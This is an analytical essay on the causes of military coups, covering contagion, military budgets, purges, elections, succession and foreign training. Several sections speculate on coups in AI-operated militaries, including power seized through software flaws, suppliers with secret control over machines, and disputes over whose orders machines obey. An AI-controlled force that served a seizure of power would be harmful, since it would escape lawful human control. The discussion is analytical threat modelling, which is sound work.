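Collier and Hoeffler put most weight on legitimacy. An army's loyalty is normally the main barrier to a coup, and rulers who took power by force can't call the method illegitimate without condemning themselves. They also lack the acceptance that comes with time. This may be why Madagascar's new leader, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, claimed to have an order from the High Constitutional Court, although he had said a day earlier that his military council had suspended the court's powers. Collier and Hoeffler treat the existence of a coup trap as a test of whether legitimacy matters. The test is weak because one coup could also make another likelier by showing that coups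 can succeed or that plotters go unpunished. They also found that democracy made no difference to the risk of a plot, which counts against the theory unless African armies judged a government's legitimacy by their own standards.

A coup can also lead to another by leaving rival factions behind. Cebotari and colleagues find that government crises increase almost as much in the year after a successful coup as they do before it, usually because the new rulers split. Burkina Faso had two successful coups in 2022, the second by officers who had turned against the leader of the first. In 2026, soldiers in Niger mutinied against a junta that had itself taken power by force three years earlier.

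People may also come to expect coups. Lehoucq examined cases where the statistical model had predicted a coup that never came, and found that they shared an "atmosphere of crisis", in which people widely believed that the president would soon fall. Plotters can exploit that belief, because officers who expect a president to fall have little reason to defend him.

Personal grudges and memories can't fully explain why coups recur. Soldiers in Guinea-Bissau overthrew the government in 1980, 1999, 2003, 2012 and 2025. Hardly anyone who took part in the 1980 coup can still have been serving in 2025. Either the army passes on the habit of intervening, or the country has lasting weaknesses that make coups more likely.

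A coup can also make the next one less likely. A failed attempt exposes disloyal officers, whom the government can then dismiss, and a successful one sometimes leads to elections. Dahl and Gleditsch model each coup's influence as fading gradually from its exact date, and find that changes toward both democracy and autocracy become much more likely after a coup. Coups that accompany mass protest tend to lead toward democracy.

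Governments that have recently faced a plot may also be better prepared for another. In a result that Collier and Hoeffler don't discuss, attempts made after a longer quiet period were more likely to succeed. A long period without coups may go with both fewer attempts and less readiness to defeat one.

### Do coups spread between countries?

A coup might encourage plotters abroad as well as at home. Cebotari and colleagues calculate that 65.4 percent of coups followed a coup in an adjacent country within five years, and 45.7 percent within two. They note that neighboring countries may be copying each other or facing the same troubles.

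Chance alone would produce much of this. If a country has four neighbors, each with an independent 5 percent risk of a coup every year, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them had a coup in the last five years, and a 34 percent chance that at least one did in the last two. The observed two-year figure is higher, so coups may cluster more than chance predicts, but a regional drought or war would cause that without any country copying another.

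Studies that tried to measure contagion directly have reached conflicting conclusions. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021) describes a global study from 1975 that found that coups spread, and a later study that found the same in Africa. But a study of Latin America over 106 years found that a coup made coups in neighboring countries less likely.

Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, argue that earlier methods couldn't separate real spreading from clustering and shared shocks. They combined extreme bounds analysis with spatial models, which estimate how events in one country depend on events in others, and found no link between recent coups in one country and coups elsewhere. They had expected this, because the processes that spread protests and other mass movements are unlikely to spread violence led by a small elite. Naunihal Singh's *The Myth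 of the Coup Contagion* (2022) similarly attributes nine attempts within twelve months to coincidence among countries that were already coup-prone.

In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, published in December 2025, the political scientists Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell argue that plotters wait to see how a foreign coup turns out, so tests that look only one to three years ahead miss its effect on other countries. Egypt's Free Officers, a group of nationalist soldiers, overthrew their king in 1952. Their leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, became a regional hero after the Suez Crisis of 1956, and officers inspired by him took power in Iraq in 1958 and later in Yemen, Libya and Sudan. Governments were watching too, and between 1955 and 1969 Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered similar conspiracies before they could succeed. Foiled plots like these would hide contagion in the statistics.

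The theory is hard to test if a coup can inspire another as much as 17 years later, as Egypt's did in Libya, because almost any coup follows some other coup within that time. The Free Officers are a convincing example mainly because later plotters openly took Nasser as their model, and few plotters leave such clear evidence.

Ben Hammou and Powell argue that coups spread in Africa today less because plotters copy methods than because they see what happens to the winners. Coup leaders in Chad and Gabon kept power through elections, despite an African Union rule against coup leaders standing, and faced almost no consequences. Support for army rule in Benin rose from under 11 percent in the survey round that ended in 2013 to 19 percent by 2021 and about a third in the latest figures reported by allAfrica. In Madagascar, more than 60 percent of people said in 2024 that the armed forces could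 remove leaders who abuse their power. These attitudes could spread across borders, but they could also develop separately in countries whose governments are failing in similar ways.

### After-effects when machines do the soldiers' work

An AI-operated force would have no unit like CAPSAT, which has helped install presidents, and no junior officers who resent the winners of the last coup. But the people who control the machines would still have their own memories and feuds. A general who had seized power once and gone unpunished would be as tempted to do it again as one who commands human troops, and would need fewer people to agree.

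Public norms and expectations would remain, because civilians hold them. A population that has come to accept army rule might keep working and paying taxes under whoever seized power. Weak foreign penalties would still encourage any coup-maker who needed recognition.

A coup in an AI-operated military could also make another likelier in a way that has no close equivalent in human armies. If someone seized power through a flaw in the machines' software, anyone else who knew of the flaw could use it until engineers fixed it. Countries that bought the same machines would share the danger. The null result from Miller and colleagues offers little reassurance here, because almost all the coups it covers needed local recruits, whom plotters can't copy from abroad. A fix could spread as fast as an attack if the victims discovered how the attack worked and told others.

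A long record without coups would also be less reassuring if a coup didn't need soldiers. In the invented example, 30 years without a coup cut the chance that a country belongs to the risky half from 50 percent to about 0.2 percent, but that calculation assumes that next year's coup would require the same things as last year's. Lehoucq's model correctly predicted 80 percent of successful coups in Latin America, and half of those it missed came in the first decades of the twentieth century, when officers were reviving the coup as a way to replace presidents. The models in the LSE study likewise missed the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023, both led by crowds rather than army units.

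## Do budget cuts, low pay and purges provoke coups?

Officers who overthrow a government can raise the military budget, which gives them a reason to stage a coup when money is short. The economist Gabriel Leon tested this idea with data on 153 countries from 1963 to 1999. He found that coups are more likely when military spending is a small share of GDP, according to a summary by Econlib (2016). An increase of one standard deviation in that share lowers the risk of a coup over five years from 18 to 8 percent, or from about 3.9 to 1.7 percent a year.

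Leon gave each country its own baseline, so military spending counts as small only by that country's own standards. Officers used to a budget of 4 percent of GDP may resent getting 3 percent, even if a neighboring country spends only 1 percent. A falling share of GDP doesn't always mean a smaller budget. If military spending grows by 20 percent while the economy grows by 50 percent, the army's share falls by a fifth even though it has more money than before.

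Turkey's military spending fell sharply as a share of GDP in the years before the 2016 coup attempt. Leon told Econlib that this was typical of countries that have a coup after a long period of democratic calm. He also said President Erdoğan had been choosing officers for loyalty over merit. A commenter on the Econlib page objected that the plotters were a small group aligned with the Gülen movement, a religious network, and did not represent the military establishment. If so, the overall military budget may have had little to do with the coup attempt.

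### Comparing successful coups with failed ones

Military spending may affect coups, but coups also affect spending, and a war or political crisis can affect both. Leon compared successful coups with failed ones to isolate the effect of coups on spending. Countries in both groups had plotters, and most had similar problems. If luck largely decides which attempts succeed, the failed coups show roughly what would have happened to spending if the successful ones had failed. Spending rose by about one percentage point of GDP more after successful coups, and under that assumption the difference is the effect of a coup succeeding.

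This comparison supports the idea that low spending causes coups, but only indirectly. If the winners of a coup take more money, money is at least a plausible motive. The comparison also rules out the after-effects of successful coups as the reason Leon found more coups where spending was low, because successful coups raise spending and so would tend to make coup-prone countries look well funded.

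The method fails if something that affects the outcome also affects spending. A politically powerful army, for example, may be more likely to win and better able to demand money afterwards. Bove and Nisticò, in *Military in Politics and Budgetary Allocations*, find that armies with more influence over policy get a larger share of national output.

Bove and Nisticò's *Coups d'état and Defense Spending* (2014) examines 20 successful and 20 failed coups one at a time instead of pooling countries. For each, it builds a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries without coups that matches the country's military spending and other conditions before the coup. The mix for Chile before its 1973 coup was about 28 percent Canada, 23 percent Malaysia, 22 percent Sri Lanka, 16 percent Spain and 11 percent Gabon, with very small shares of two other countries. Seven years after the coup, Chile's military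 spending as a share of GDP was 2.8 percentage points higher than the mix's.

Bove and Nisticò conclude that successful coups tend to raise spending substantially and that failed ones have smaller effects. Combining their estimates for the 40 cases gives a less tidy picture:

| Change in military spending, in points of GDP | 20 successful coups | 20 failed coups |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a rise / with a fall | 11 / 9 | 11 / 9 |
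| Mean change | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Median change | +0.27 | +0.12 |
| Average size of change, in either direction | 0.96 | 0.52 |

Two failed coups, in Morocco in 1971 and Zambia in 1980, account for most of the mean rise in spending after failed coups. Spending changed more after successful coups, but it rose in some cases and fell in others. The largest fall, 2.9 points, followed Portugal's 1974 coup, which led to democracy. Some of the increases also had other causes, such as Argentina's war over the Falklands in 1982.

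These cases therefore give only weak support to Leon's finding that successful coups raise military spending. They also leave out countries that had coups in quick succession, because the method needs a long period without coups before and after each one. Armies may press their demands hardest in those countries.

### What the money buys

A large military budget doesn't necessarily make soldiers content. *Military spending as a coup-proofing strategy* (Sabaté Domingo, Espuelas and Herranz-Loncán, 2017) argues from Spain's budgets between 1850 and 1915 that the total can hide important changes in how the money is spent. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for more than 30 years, first spent heavily on training. After his officers forced him to dismiss a prime minister in 1966, he kept military spending high but let much of it go to graft.

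*Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012) uses spending per soldier to measure both how contented and how capable soldiers are. Because well-equipped soldiers may be less willing to stage a coup but better at it, Powell estimates attempts and their success in two linked stages. The study covers 151 countries from the early 1960s to 2008 and finds that several kinds of coup-proofing go with fewer attempts and a lower chance of success. Once the model includes military conditions, the economy has little effect of its own. Powell concludes that it matters only because it gives governments the means to coup-proof. If that is right, rich countries are protected partly by their ability to keep soldiers satisfied, and they would lose that protection if AI replaced the soldiers.

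Powell would rather have measured grievances such as pay cuts and forced resignations, but used spending per soldier as a substitute. News reports seldom mention such grievances unless a coup follows. In Mauritania in 2008, for instance, a coup followed the dismissal of the heads of every branch of the armed forces. That case can't show how risky such dismissals are without a list of leaders who made similar ones and stayed in power.

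### The bargain between government and army

An army strong enough to protect a government is usually strong enough to remove it. Bove and Nisticò draw on two theoretical models from 2010, one by Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni and the other by Besley and Robinson, in which rulers respond to this risk by paying soldiers an "efficiency wage", more than is needed to recruit them, so that they have something to lose by rebelling.

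A government can also keep its army weak to prevent a coup. *Soldiers or Bureaucrats?* (Leon 2009) models a politician who either prepares the army for war or gives it civilian work, such as building roads. In the model, only an army that is ready for war can stage a successful coup. The politician can safely give the army civilian work if war is unlikely. If war is very likely, the army is ready, but its general would rather fight than govern. The model therefore predicts that coups are most common when war is moderately likely, and Leon finds that pattern in data on civilian governments from 1965 to 1999.

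Collier and Hoeffler add the possibility that the army makes threats. In simplified form, a government in their model chooses military spending, M, to maximize

bM − (c/2)M² − rM − M

Here b is the value of defense, c is how quickly extra spending loses its value, and r is the coup risk that comes with each unit of spending, because a larger army has more officers who might rebel. The last term is the cost of the money. The best choice is

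M = (b − r − 1) / c

If b is 5 and c is 1, raising r from 1 to 2 cuts the best level of spending from 3 to 2. A government that fears its officers should therefore spend less on them.

That changes if the officers can threaten to make a coup more likely unless they get more money. When the risk of a coup is low, the threat carries little weight and could get them purged, but when the risk is high, the government is better off paying. In worldwide data on successful coups, Collier and Hoeffler find that a higher risk goes with lower military spending when the risk is below about 9 percent a year, and with higher spending when it is above that.

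In Collier and Hoeffler's African data, a higher coup risk always goes with higher military spending, which reduces successful coups but has less effect on plots and failed attempts. They explain this by arguing that coups are common enough in Africa to make extortion worthwhile. But they estimate the risk for a country with average African characteristics at almost double the worldwide figure of 1.57 percent, or about 3 percent. Because 3 percent is far below 9 percent, something other than the level of risk must explain at least part of the difference.

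These reactions make it hard to tell whether money prevents coups. Where frightened governments pay more, the money will look ineffective even if it helps. In safer countries, a government that fears a coup may cut spending, and if a coup then happens, the cut will seem to have provoked it. Leon's main result could arise this way even if officers didn't care about money. A country baseline wouldn't prevent this, because a government's fears change from year to year.

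### Generals and junior soldiers

More money for the army may not reach the people who are angry. Bove and Nisticò point to Nigeria in 1966 and Liberia in 1980, where the rulers and senior officers came from different ethnic groups than most of the lower ranks. They argue that a bigger budget in such an army may not stop junior officers and ordinary soldiers who feel marginalized from staging a coup. Samuel Doe, a master sergeant, led Liberia's coup. Over the next seven years, military spending there averaged about 1.6 percentage points of GDP more than in its synthetic control.

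Junior soldiers who only want to be paid can mutiny without trying to overthrow anyone. American soldiers did this in June 1783, when they surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress was meeting and demanded their back pay. Coup datasets leave out mutinies like this because nobody tries to remove the head of government. The datasets therefore include only the pay disputes that became coup attempts, and we can learn little from them about how often low pay leads to other kinds of disobedience.

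### When leaders purge

Dismissing dangerous officers can set off the coup it was meant to prevent. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours, Musharraf's supporters had arrested Sharif and taken over the main state buildings. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, gives similar examples from Uganda in 1971 and Guinea-Bissau in 1998, and asks why any leader would take the risk.

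The answer depends on how the officers' chances will change. Let p₁ be their chance of staging a successful coup now and p₂ their chance later if the leader does nothing. A purge of severity c reduces the later chance to p₂ / (1 + c). The officers will put up with the purge if they would still be at least as strong later as they are now:

p₂ / (1 + c) ≥ p₁, or c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1

If the officers' chance of a successful coup is 30 percent today but they expect it to recover to 60 percent, the leader can safely carry out a purge of up to c = 1, which halves their later chance to 30 percent. If their chance is 60 percent today and they expect it to fall to 30 percent, no purge is safe, and they may attempt a coup even without one.

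Leaders would therefore be expected to purge when officers are temporarily weak, not when the danger of a coup is greatest. Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders of 111 dictatorships from 1969 to 2003, who purged officers in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Purges were more common, and reached higher ranks, when a country's estimated coup risk was below its usual level. The test is indirect because the risk estimates come from a regression, and the leaders may have judged the danger differently.

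If leaders mostly carry out purges when it is safe to do so, the purges that happen will seem less likely to provoke coups than purges in general would be. Purges were still associated with more coups in the extreme bounds analysis, although some of those purges may have been responses to the coups.

Most purges don't lead to a coup attempt. *Purging Militaries* introduces a dataset of 1,007 purges by 566 leaders in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005. Powell and Thyne's list has only 457 coup attempts worldwide over the longer period from 1950 to 2010. Even if each attempt had been a response to a different purge, more than half of the purges would not have led to one.

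The method of a purge may also matter. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* suggests that executions may signal strength but make surviving elites fear they could be next, while demotions are less alarming but can look weak. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing senior officers could also deter unrest outside the army by showing that the regime can remove powerful people.

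### Who would have a grievance about money?

The lower ranks could not mutiny over pay if machines had replaced them. Commanders and technicians could still resent their pay, but they would be a much smaller group. In Collier and Hoeffler's model, having fewer officers lowers the risk of a coup. If each of 1,000 officers has a 0.004 percent chance of starting a coup in a given year, the total risk is about 4 percent. With only 20 people commanding the machines, each with the same chance, it would be about 0.08 percent.

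That assumes each of the 20 is no more likely to act than an officer today. If they could act without recruiting anyone, they might be much more willing to try. The total risk would return to 4 percent if each became 50 times more likely to start a coup. Nobody knows whether the multiple would be larger or smaller.

In an AI-operated military, more of the budget would go to suppliers, which might give them the leverage that Collier and Hoeffler attribute to officers. In their model, a threat works if refusing it greatly increases the danger and the government can't easily punish whoever made it. Officers can go only as far as their soldiers will follow, but a supplier with secret control over the machines wouldn't have that limit. A government that needed the supplier's updates might also be unable to dismiss it. However, a supplier would still have to consider its shareholders, employees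 and other customers, and most companies that lose a contract look for another one.

The usual measures of soldiers' contentment would also stop working. If a government replaced nine-tenths of its soldiers with machines and kept the same budget, spending per soldier would rise tenfold. A model like Powell's would then predict a much lower risk of a coup, even if the money went to the machines and the remaining soldiers were furious.

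Robots could make the bargain easier to manage in one way. A government can't switch off a human army in peacetime, but it could lock up robots or store their ammunition separately. This would protect the government from generals and suppliers only if they didn't control the locks, and it would be impractical for robots that have to guard the capital every day.

### The risk during the changeover

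Replacing officers with AI would itself be a mass dismissal, while those officers still had weapons and troops. This suggests coup risk could rise during the changeover, even if it fell afterwards.

Sudduth's model gives a reason to expect this. In the model, officers tolerate a purge because they expect to recover, but officers permanently replaced by machines would have no such expectation. For them, c would be very large and the later chance of a successful coup would be close to zero, so they would gain nothing by waiting. The model also assumes that a failed coup leaves officers with nothing, when in practice they might be executed. The formula from Gassebner and colleagues accounts for that risk, and it also implies that officers with no career left to lose will attempt a coup even when it is less likely to succeed.

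A pension worth as much as the lost career would restore their caution, but only if the officers trusted the government to keep paying it. In Sudduth's model, leaders share resources with officers because the officers could otherwise remove them. Leaders would no longer have that reason to share once machines had taken over the officers' work. The promise of a pension would be more credible where courts enforce pension rights against the government.

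Governments at high risk of a coup might also be among the most eager to automate their militaries. Collier and Hoeffler find that governments at higher risk keep fewer soldiers for the same level of spending. The rest of the money must go to equipment or higher pay, though their data don't show which. If it goes to equipment, fear of a coup already leads some governments to replace soldiers with machines, and automation could happen first in the countries where the transition is most dangerous.

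There are several reasons to doubt that the danger would be large. Sudduth counted only political dismissals, which remove particular rivals who often have followers, and not ordinary redundancies. A government could also automate without dismissing many people, by recruiting fewer soldiers and letting others retire. Machines would probably replace sentries and drivers before generals, and generals might welcome forces that follow orders more readily.

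The United States drastically cut its army after the Revolutionary War and did not face a coup. Powell recounts that the government reduced the Continental Army to 700 men within six months of the war's end, and soon kept only 80 privates and a few officers, none above captain. The cuts came shortly after the Philadelphia mutiny, so the soldiers had grievances. But the war was over and many of them had civilian lives to return to, unlike career officers in a country with few other good jobs.

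Statistics on army size show little sign that cuts generally lead to coups. In the extreme bounds analysis, coups were not consistently more or less likely in years when a country had an unusually small army. But that test doesn't isolate sudden cuts, and the effects of having fewer potential plotters but more resentful ones could cancel out.

The evidence most strongly supports the narrower inference that a government runs a real risk of a coup if it announces that machines will soon replace senior officers or elite units near the capital, and leaves those officers in command until the machines arrive. The evidence that a slow reduction in personnel with reliable pensions would provoke a coup is much weaker.

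A better test would need a list of large cuts in military personnel, including those that provoked no reaction. The list would need to record how quickly each government made the cuts, how much warning it gave, which ranks lost their jobs and what compensation they received. Researchers could then compare coup attempts just before and during the cuts with attempts in similar countries that made no such cuts. Even then, the data would cover only soldiers who were replaced by other people or not replaced at all, and not soldiers replaced by AI.

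## When in a leader's rule do coups happen?

Some leaders fall within months of taking office and others only after decades. To describe how the danger changes, researchers use a hazard rate, which is the chance that a leader still in office at the start of a year will lose power in a coup during that year. Suppose 100 leaders take office at the same time, and that some of them later retire, lose elections or die:

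| Year in office | Leaders left at the start | Coups that year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 5% |

Fewer coups happen in a leader's tenth year of rule than in the third, but only because fewer leaders are still in power by then. Those who remain are as likely to face a coup that year as they were in their third.

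### Early danger and old age

The risk of a coup tends to be highest at the start of a leader's rule. Bienen and van de Walle found in 1991 that leaders, especially dictators, become less likely to lose power the longer they have held it. That result covers every way of losing power, not only coups. *Autocratic Elections* (Knutsen, Nygård and Wig, 2017) cites similar findings in more recent research, including Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012).

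Svolik traces the decline to a struggle between a dictator and the allies who share power. The allies protect themselves mainly by threatening to overthrow a dictator who tries to take more than the agreed share. But they can't see everything the dictator does, and a coup is so risky that they may let a small power grab pass. A dictator who gets away with enough of these grabs becomes too strong for them to threaten. As with the age of regimes, part of the decline would happen anyway because the weakest dictators tend to be overthrown early.

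The risk of a coup can rise again when a leader grows old, because supporters start to worry about who will reward them once the leader is gone. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017, when he was 93 and had ruled for 37 years. *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman, 2023) attributes his fall to his decision to make his wife his successor, which left her rivals no other way to power.

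*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. After the same number of years on the throne, a monarch crowned at 40 was about a fifth more likely to be deposed than one crowned at 30. With a different list of depositions, though, age made no clear difference. Modern dictators often die in office, and their regimes usually continue after their deaths.

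### What an election tells plotters

A large share of coup attempts in dictatorships come soon after elections. Wig and Rød (2016), in *Cues to Coup Plotters*, argue that insiders see from a poor result, or a strong reaction from the opposition, that a revolution might succeed. A revolution could cost them their privileges, so they remove the leader first, which they may do to appease the opposition or to repress it more harshly. The paper's statistical analysis of many countries supports this argument.

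Guatemala's election of March 1982 seems to have triggered a coup. The military regime's chosen candidate won, allegations of fraud led to protests and violence, and on March 23 officers seized power to "restore order". But Knutsen and colleagues point out that the choice of candidate may already have angered part of the army, in which case the coup might have happened without the election.

If plotters do learn from votes, election results should matter most where votes reflect what people want. *From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks* (2019) tests this by comparing electoral systems. Where the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority, many people vote tactically for someone who isn't their first choice, so the totals are a weaker measure of real support. The winner's vote share doesn't predict coup attempts in those systems, but in others, winners with larger shares face fewer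 attempts. Countries with different electoral systems also differ in other ways, but it is hard to see why those differences would produce this pattern.

### Dangerous now, safer later

Dictators keep holding elections despite the risk, partly because elections can strengthen them later. The results show where the opposition lives, which helps a regime decide whom to buy off and whom to repress. Running a campaign also gives the ruling party and the police practice in working together. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party won elections for decades this way.

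Knutsen and colleagues tested both effects on 259 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2008. Elections for chief executive took place in 10 percent of the country-years, but 35 percent of the 199 regime breakdowns happened in those years. This means regimes broke down in about 18 percent of election years and just under 4 percent of other years.

These figures include regimes that lost an election or fell to a revolution, which overstates the danger of a coup. But they also miss coups that replaced the leader and left the regime in place. For example, the data don't count Guatemala's 1982 coup as a breakdown. Dictators may also call elections because they are already in trouble. The spread of elections in other countries can push a dictator into holding one regardless of conditions at home, so Knutsen and colleagues used it to account for this problem, and they still found a short-term danger.

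The later benefit is less certain. In one model it outweighs the initial danger after about six years, but in some others it is too weak to detect. Both effects appear only when more than one party can legally compete.

An example shows why a dictator might accept this trade. With a steady risk of 4 percent a year, the chance of falling within five years is about 18 percent. If an election raises the risk to 10 percent in the first year and then lowers it to 2 percent in each of the next four, the five-year chance is about 17 percent.

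### Guinea-Bissau's missing result

Months before Guinea-Bissau's election of November 2025, people disagreed about whether Umaro Sissoco Embaló was still lawfully president. He had taken office in February 2020, but the highest court did not validate his election until that September. The opposition counted his five-year term from February, and the government counted it from September. The court then barred a leading opponent, Domingos Simões Pereira, from standing.

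Voting took place on November 23. Another opposition candidate, Fernando Dias da Costa, claimed victory before the official results. UNDP reports that Embaló's camp said it was confident of winning but urged people to wait, while allAfrica reports that both men claimed to have won. On November 26, a day before the results were due, senior officers reportedly detained Embaló at the presidential palace. Pereira was among those arrested, and Dias reportedly took refuge in the Nigerian embassy.

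The officers can't have been reacting to official vote shares, the clearest signal in Wig and Rød's theory, although Dias's claim may have had a similar effect. The timing suggests another advantage of acting during an election. By moving a day before officials were to announce a winner, the officers avoided having to defy that person as well as the sitting president.

The election was probably not the only cause. Embaló had survived a coup attempt in 2022 and twice dissolved parliament, and the army had often intervened before. Some also allege that Embaló was involved in the coup. If he was, the coup was closer to a leader canceling an election to avoid losing it.

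### Protests as a signal

Plotters can learn from protests much as they do from elections. An officer who wants the president gone can't safely ask colleagues whether they agree. But when a large crowd fills the capital, every officer sees it and knows that the others have seen it too. Casper and Tyson (2014), whose work Knutsen and colleagues draw on, argue that this shared information helps members of the elite coordinate a coup.

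Protests may encourage a leader's rivals to stage a coup because they expect the protesters to support them. The leader's allies may also stage one to stop the protests from becoming a revolution. In Madagascar in 2025, an army unit sided with the protesters and then took power itself.

Researchers can't easily measure how much protests add to the risk of a coup, because food shortages or a stolen election could cause both. Riots were a robust predictor in the extreme bounds analysis with country baselines, but those baselines can't account for a temporary crisis that angers both the public and the army.

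### The heir as protector and rival

When a ruler has no heir, supporters have reason to worry about the future, and perhaps to seize power before someone else does. Naming an heir reassures them, but the heir then has allies, status and a motive to take over early. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits, mostly solves the problem of heirs seizing the throne early, because a son is young enough to wait. Suppose everyone in a royal family lives to 60, and the king is 45. A brother of 35 who is next in line will reign for 10 years if he waits, or 25 if he seizes the throne now. If a failed coup means he never reigns, a coup is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 10/25, or 40 percent. A son of 23 will reign for 22 years if he waits, or 37 if he seizes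 the throne now, so he needs a chance above about 59 percent.

Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on their 961 monarchs. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic opponents forced them to abdicate, murdered them or killed them in a civil war, so their measure covers more than coups. The last column below shows depositions divided by total years of rule, which is a rough average hazard.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
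|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7 |
| Election by the elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 4.0 |
| Next brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 6.3 |

Primogeniture looks about three times as safe as election when measured by the share of monarchs deposed, but more than five times as safe when measured by the hazard, which is the risk of being deposed per unit of time in power. The two measures differ because monarchs under primogeniture reigned longer and so had more years in which someone could depose them.

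Some of that gap has other causes, such as parliaments and foreign threats. After adjusting for these, Kokkonen and Sundell estimate that primogeniture cut the hazard by about 62 percent compared with election. When they used only changes within the same state, the reduction was 66 percent. Inheritance by brothers was more dangerous for rulers than election, which suggests an heir of similar age is worse than no heir.

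However, their coding may favor primogeniture. They count a new succession law only if it produced at least one orderly succession and the new monarch survived the first year. If a king adopted primogeniture and rivals overthrew his son within months, they would code both reigns under the old system.

Too few ruling monarchies remain for a strong modern test. Among nine that have had 44 monarchs since 1900, the three that practice primogeniture had no depositions, while each of the other six had at least one. In Qatar, one of those six, the emir's son deposed him in 1995, so a young heir doesn't always wait to inherit.

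### Succession rules in modern dictatorships

In *Countering Coups*, Frantz and Stein (2017) find that dictators with established succession rules face fewer coup attempts. They argue that the rules give some elites more to gain from waiting than from plotting, which makes it harder for the others to find partners. A named successor who is willing to wait may also defend the ruler, so plotters would have to defeat both.

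Sharman doubts that succession rules explain the lower risk of coups. Using a random forest to estimate coup risk in 2,400 country-years across 103 countries, Sharman finds that dictatorships are less likely to have a vice president when the risk is high. Dictators may name successors because they are already safe. If so, comparing dictators who have successors with those who don't will exaggerate how much a successor protects them. Both explanations can be partly true, since a successor might make a safe dictator safer.

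Naming a successor also disappoints everyone else who hoped to rule. Mexican presidents managed this by choosing their successor from the cabinet near the end of their term, while making it look as if three or four ministers were still being considered. The losers had little time to react, and power changed hands peacefully every six years from 1934 to 2000.

A ruler's death can lead to conflict even when it is natural. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* covers 28 states over 800 years and finds that the risk of civil war rose substantially after a monarch died naturally, but less where the eldest son inherited. Because rivals can't choose when a natural death happens, this is better evidence than most that a vacant throne causes conflict, although the study is about civil wars rather than coups.

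### Whose orders would the machines follow?

Disputed elections and vacant offices would probably remain dangerous with AI-operated forces, because they leave it unclear whose orders are lawful. In Guinea-Bissau, machines programmed to obey the lawful president would have needed a rule for determining when Embaló's term ended. If they had to obey him until officials certified a new winner, he would have had a reason to delay the count. If they stood down during any dispute, a few units exempt from standing down could have taken the capital, as in Davidson's scenario.

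A dispute would matter less to someone whose commands the machines follow regardless of the law. It could still give civilians a reason to accept the takeover afterwards, much like the court order that Madagascar's new leader claimed to have.

Elections and protests affect the risk of a coup partly by changing officers' guesses about one another. As with economic slumps, this effect should weaken as the number of officers falls. Insiders might also have less reason to remove an unpopular leader if they expected machines to put down a revolution. Losing an election could then be less dangerous for a dictator than it is today.

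The early danger could also shrink if a new leader gained full command of the machines on the first day and didn't need years to promote loyal officers. But the previous leader's access would have to end at the same moment. Otherwise, two people could command the same force, and the handover would be the most dangerous day of the new leader's rule.

An heir would still reassure an aging ruler's commanders and suppliers, because they would want to know who would pay them next. But an heir who already commanded some of the machines would be a more serious rival than one who had to recruit officers. A government could delay the heir's access to the machines until the ruler died, which would make a coup harder but leave the heir with a motive to murder the ruler. If there were no heir, machines that obeyed only the ruler would have no lawful commander after the ruler's death, and the first person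 to gain control of them could take power.

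## Do foreign training and aid conditions change coup risk?

Other governments can affect the risk of a coup by training a country's officers or by cutting off aid after a coup. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's coup of March 2012, had studied English in Texas, intelligence in Arizona and infantry tactics in Georgia at American expense.

Savage and Caverley's *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (2017) tested whether such cases are exceptions. Its data cover 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and come mainly from International Military Education and Training (IMET), a US program that teaches foreign officers about human rights and civilian control as well as military skills. Their summary for War on the Rocks, *Training the Man on Horseback* (2017), reports that the military backed a coup attempt in 5.3 percent of cases where a country had received training the year before, and in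 2.7 percent where it had not.

The raw comparison is unfair because the second group includes countries too rich to qualify for IMET, such as Japan and much of western Europe. But the risk still roughly doubled after Savage and Caverley adjusted for income, growth, democracy, civil war, the time since the last coup and other conditions. Savage's *Europe is training military forces in weak states* puts the increase for an average country at from 1 to 2 percent a year.

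### Why training might be riskier than money

Savage and Caverley argue that foreign training gives officers skills and a reputation that their government can't take back. When a foreign donor pays for weapons, by contrast, the government can spend the money it saves on a rival guard force. Saddam Hussein seems to have recognized this difference. During Iraq's war with Iran, he accepted advanced weapons but refused to send soldiers abroad to learn to use them.

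Two other results fit this argument. US military aid other than training had no detectable effect on coups, and training had no detectable effect on coups without military backing. If countries that received training were simply less stable, they would probably have had more coups both with and without military backing.

Training can help plotters by teaching them to communicate securely and lead small units, and a prestigious course abroad may persuade others to follow them. Officers also make friends they can trust. Three of the four junior officers who began Gambia's 1994 coup had trained in the United States, and the plotters in Guinea in 2008 could speak to one another in German, which they had learned while training with the German army. A government may also treat trained officers leniently after a failed coup because they are hard to replace. After a failed coup in Thailand in 1981,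 the 52 members of a group led by US-trained officers spent five weeks in jail and rejoined the army after an apology ceremony. In the formula from Gassebner and colleagues, skills and friends raise the chance of success, p, while leniency makes the consequences of failure, C, less severe.

### Do officers learn to respect civilian rule?

Ruby and Gibler argued in 2010 that US training should make coups less likely, because foreign officers learn about civilian control in class and see it at work while living in the United States. They studied officers in the two most senior grades of war college training, most of whom were funded by their own governments. IMET also trains junior officers, who lead many coups. Both studies could therefore be right, if a year at a war college makes colonels more cautious about coups and an infantry course makes captains better able to carry them out.

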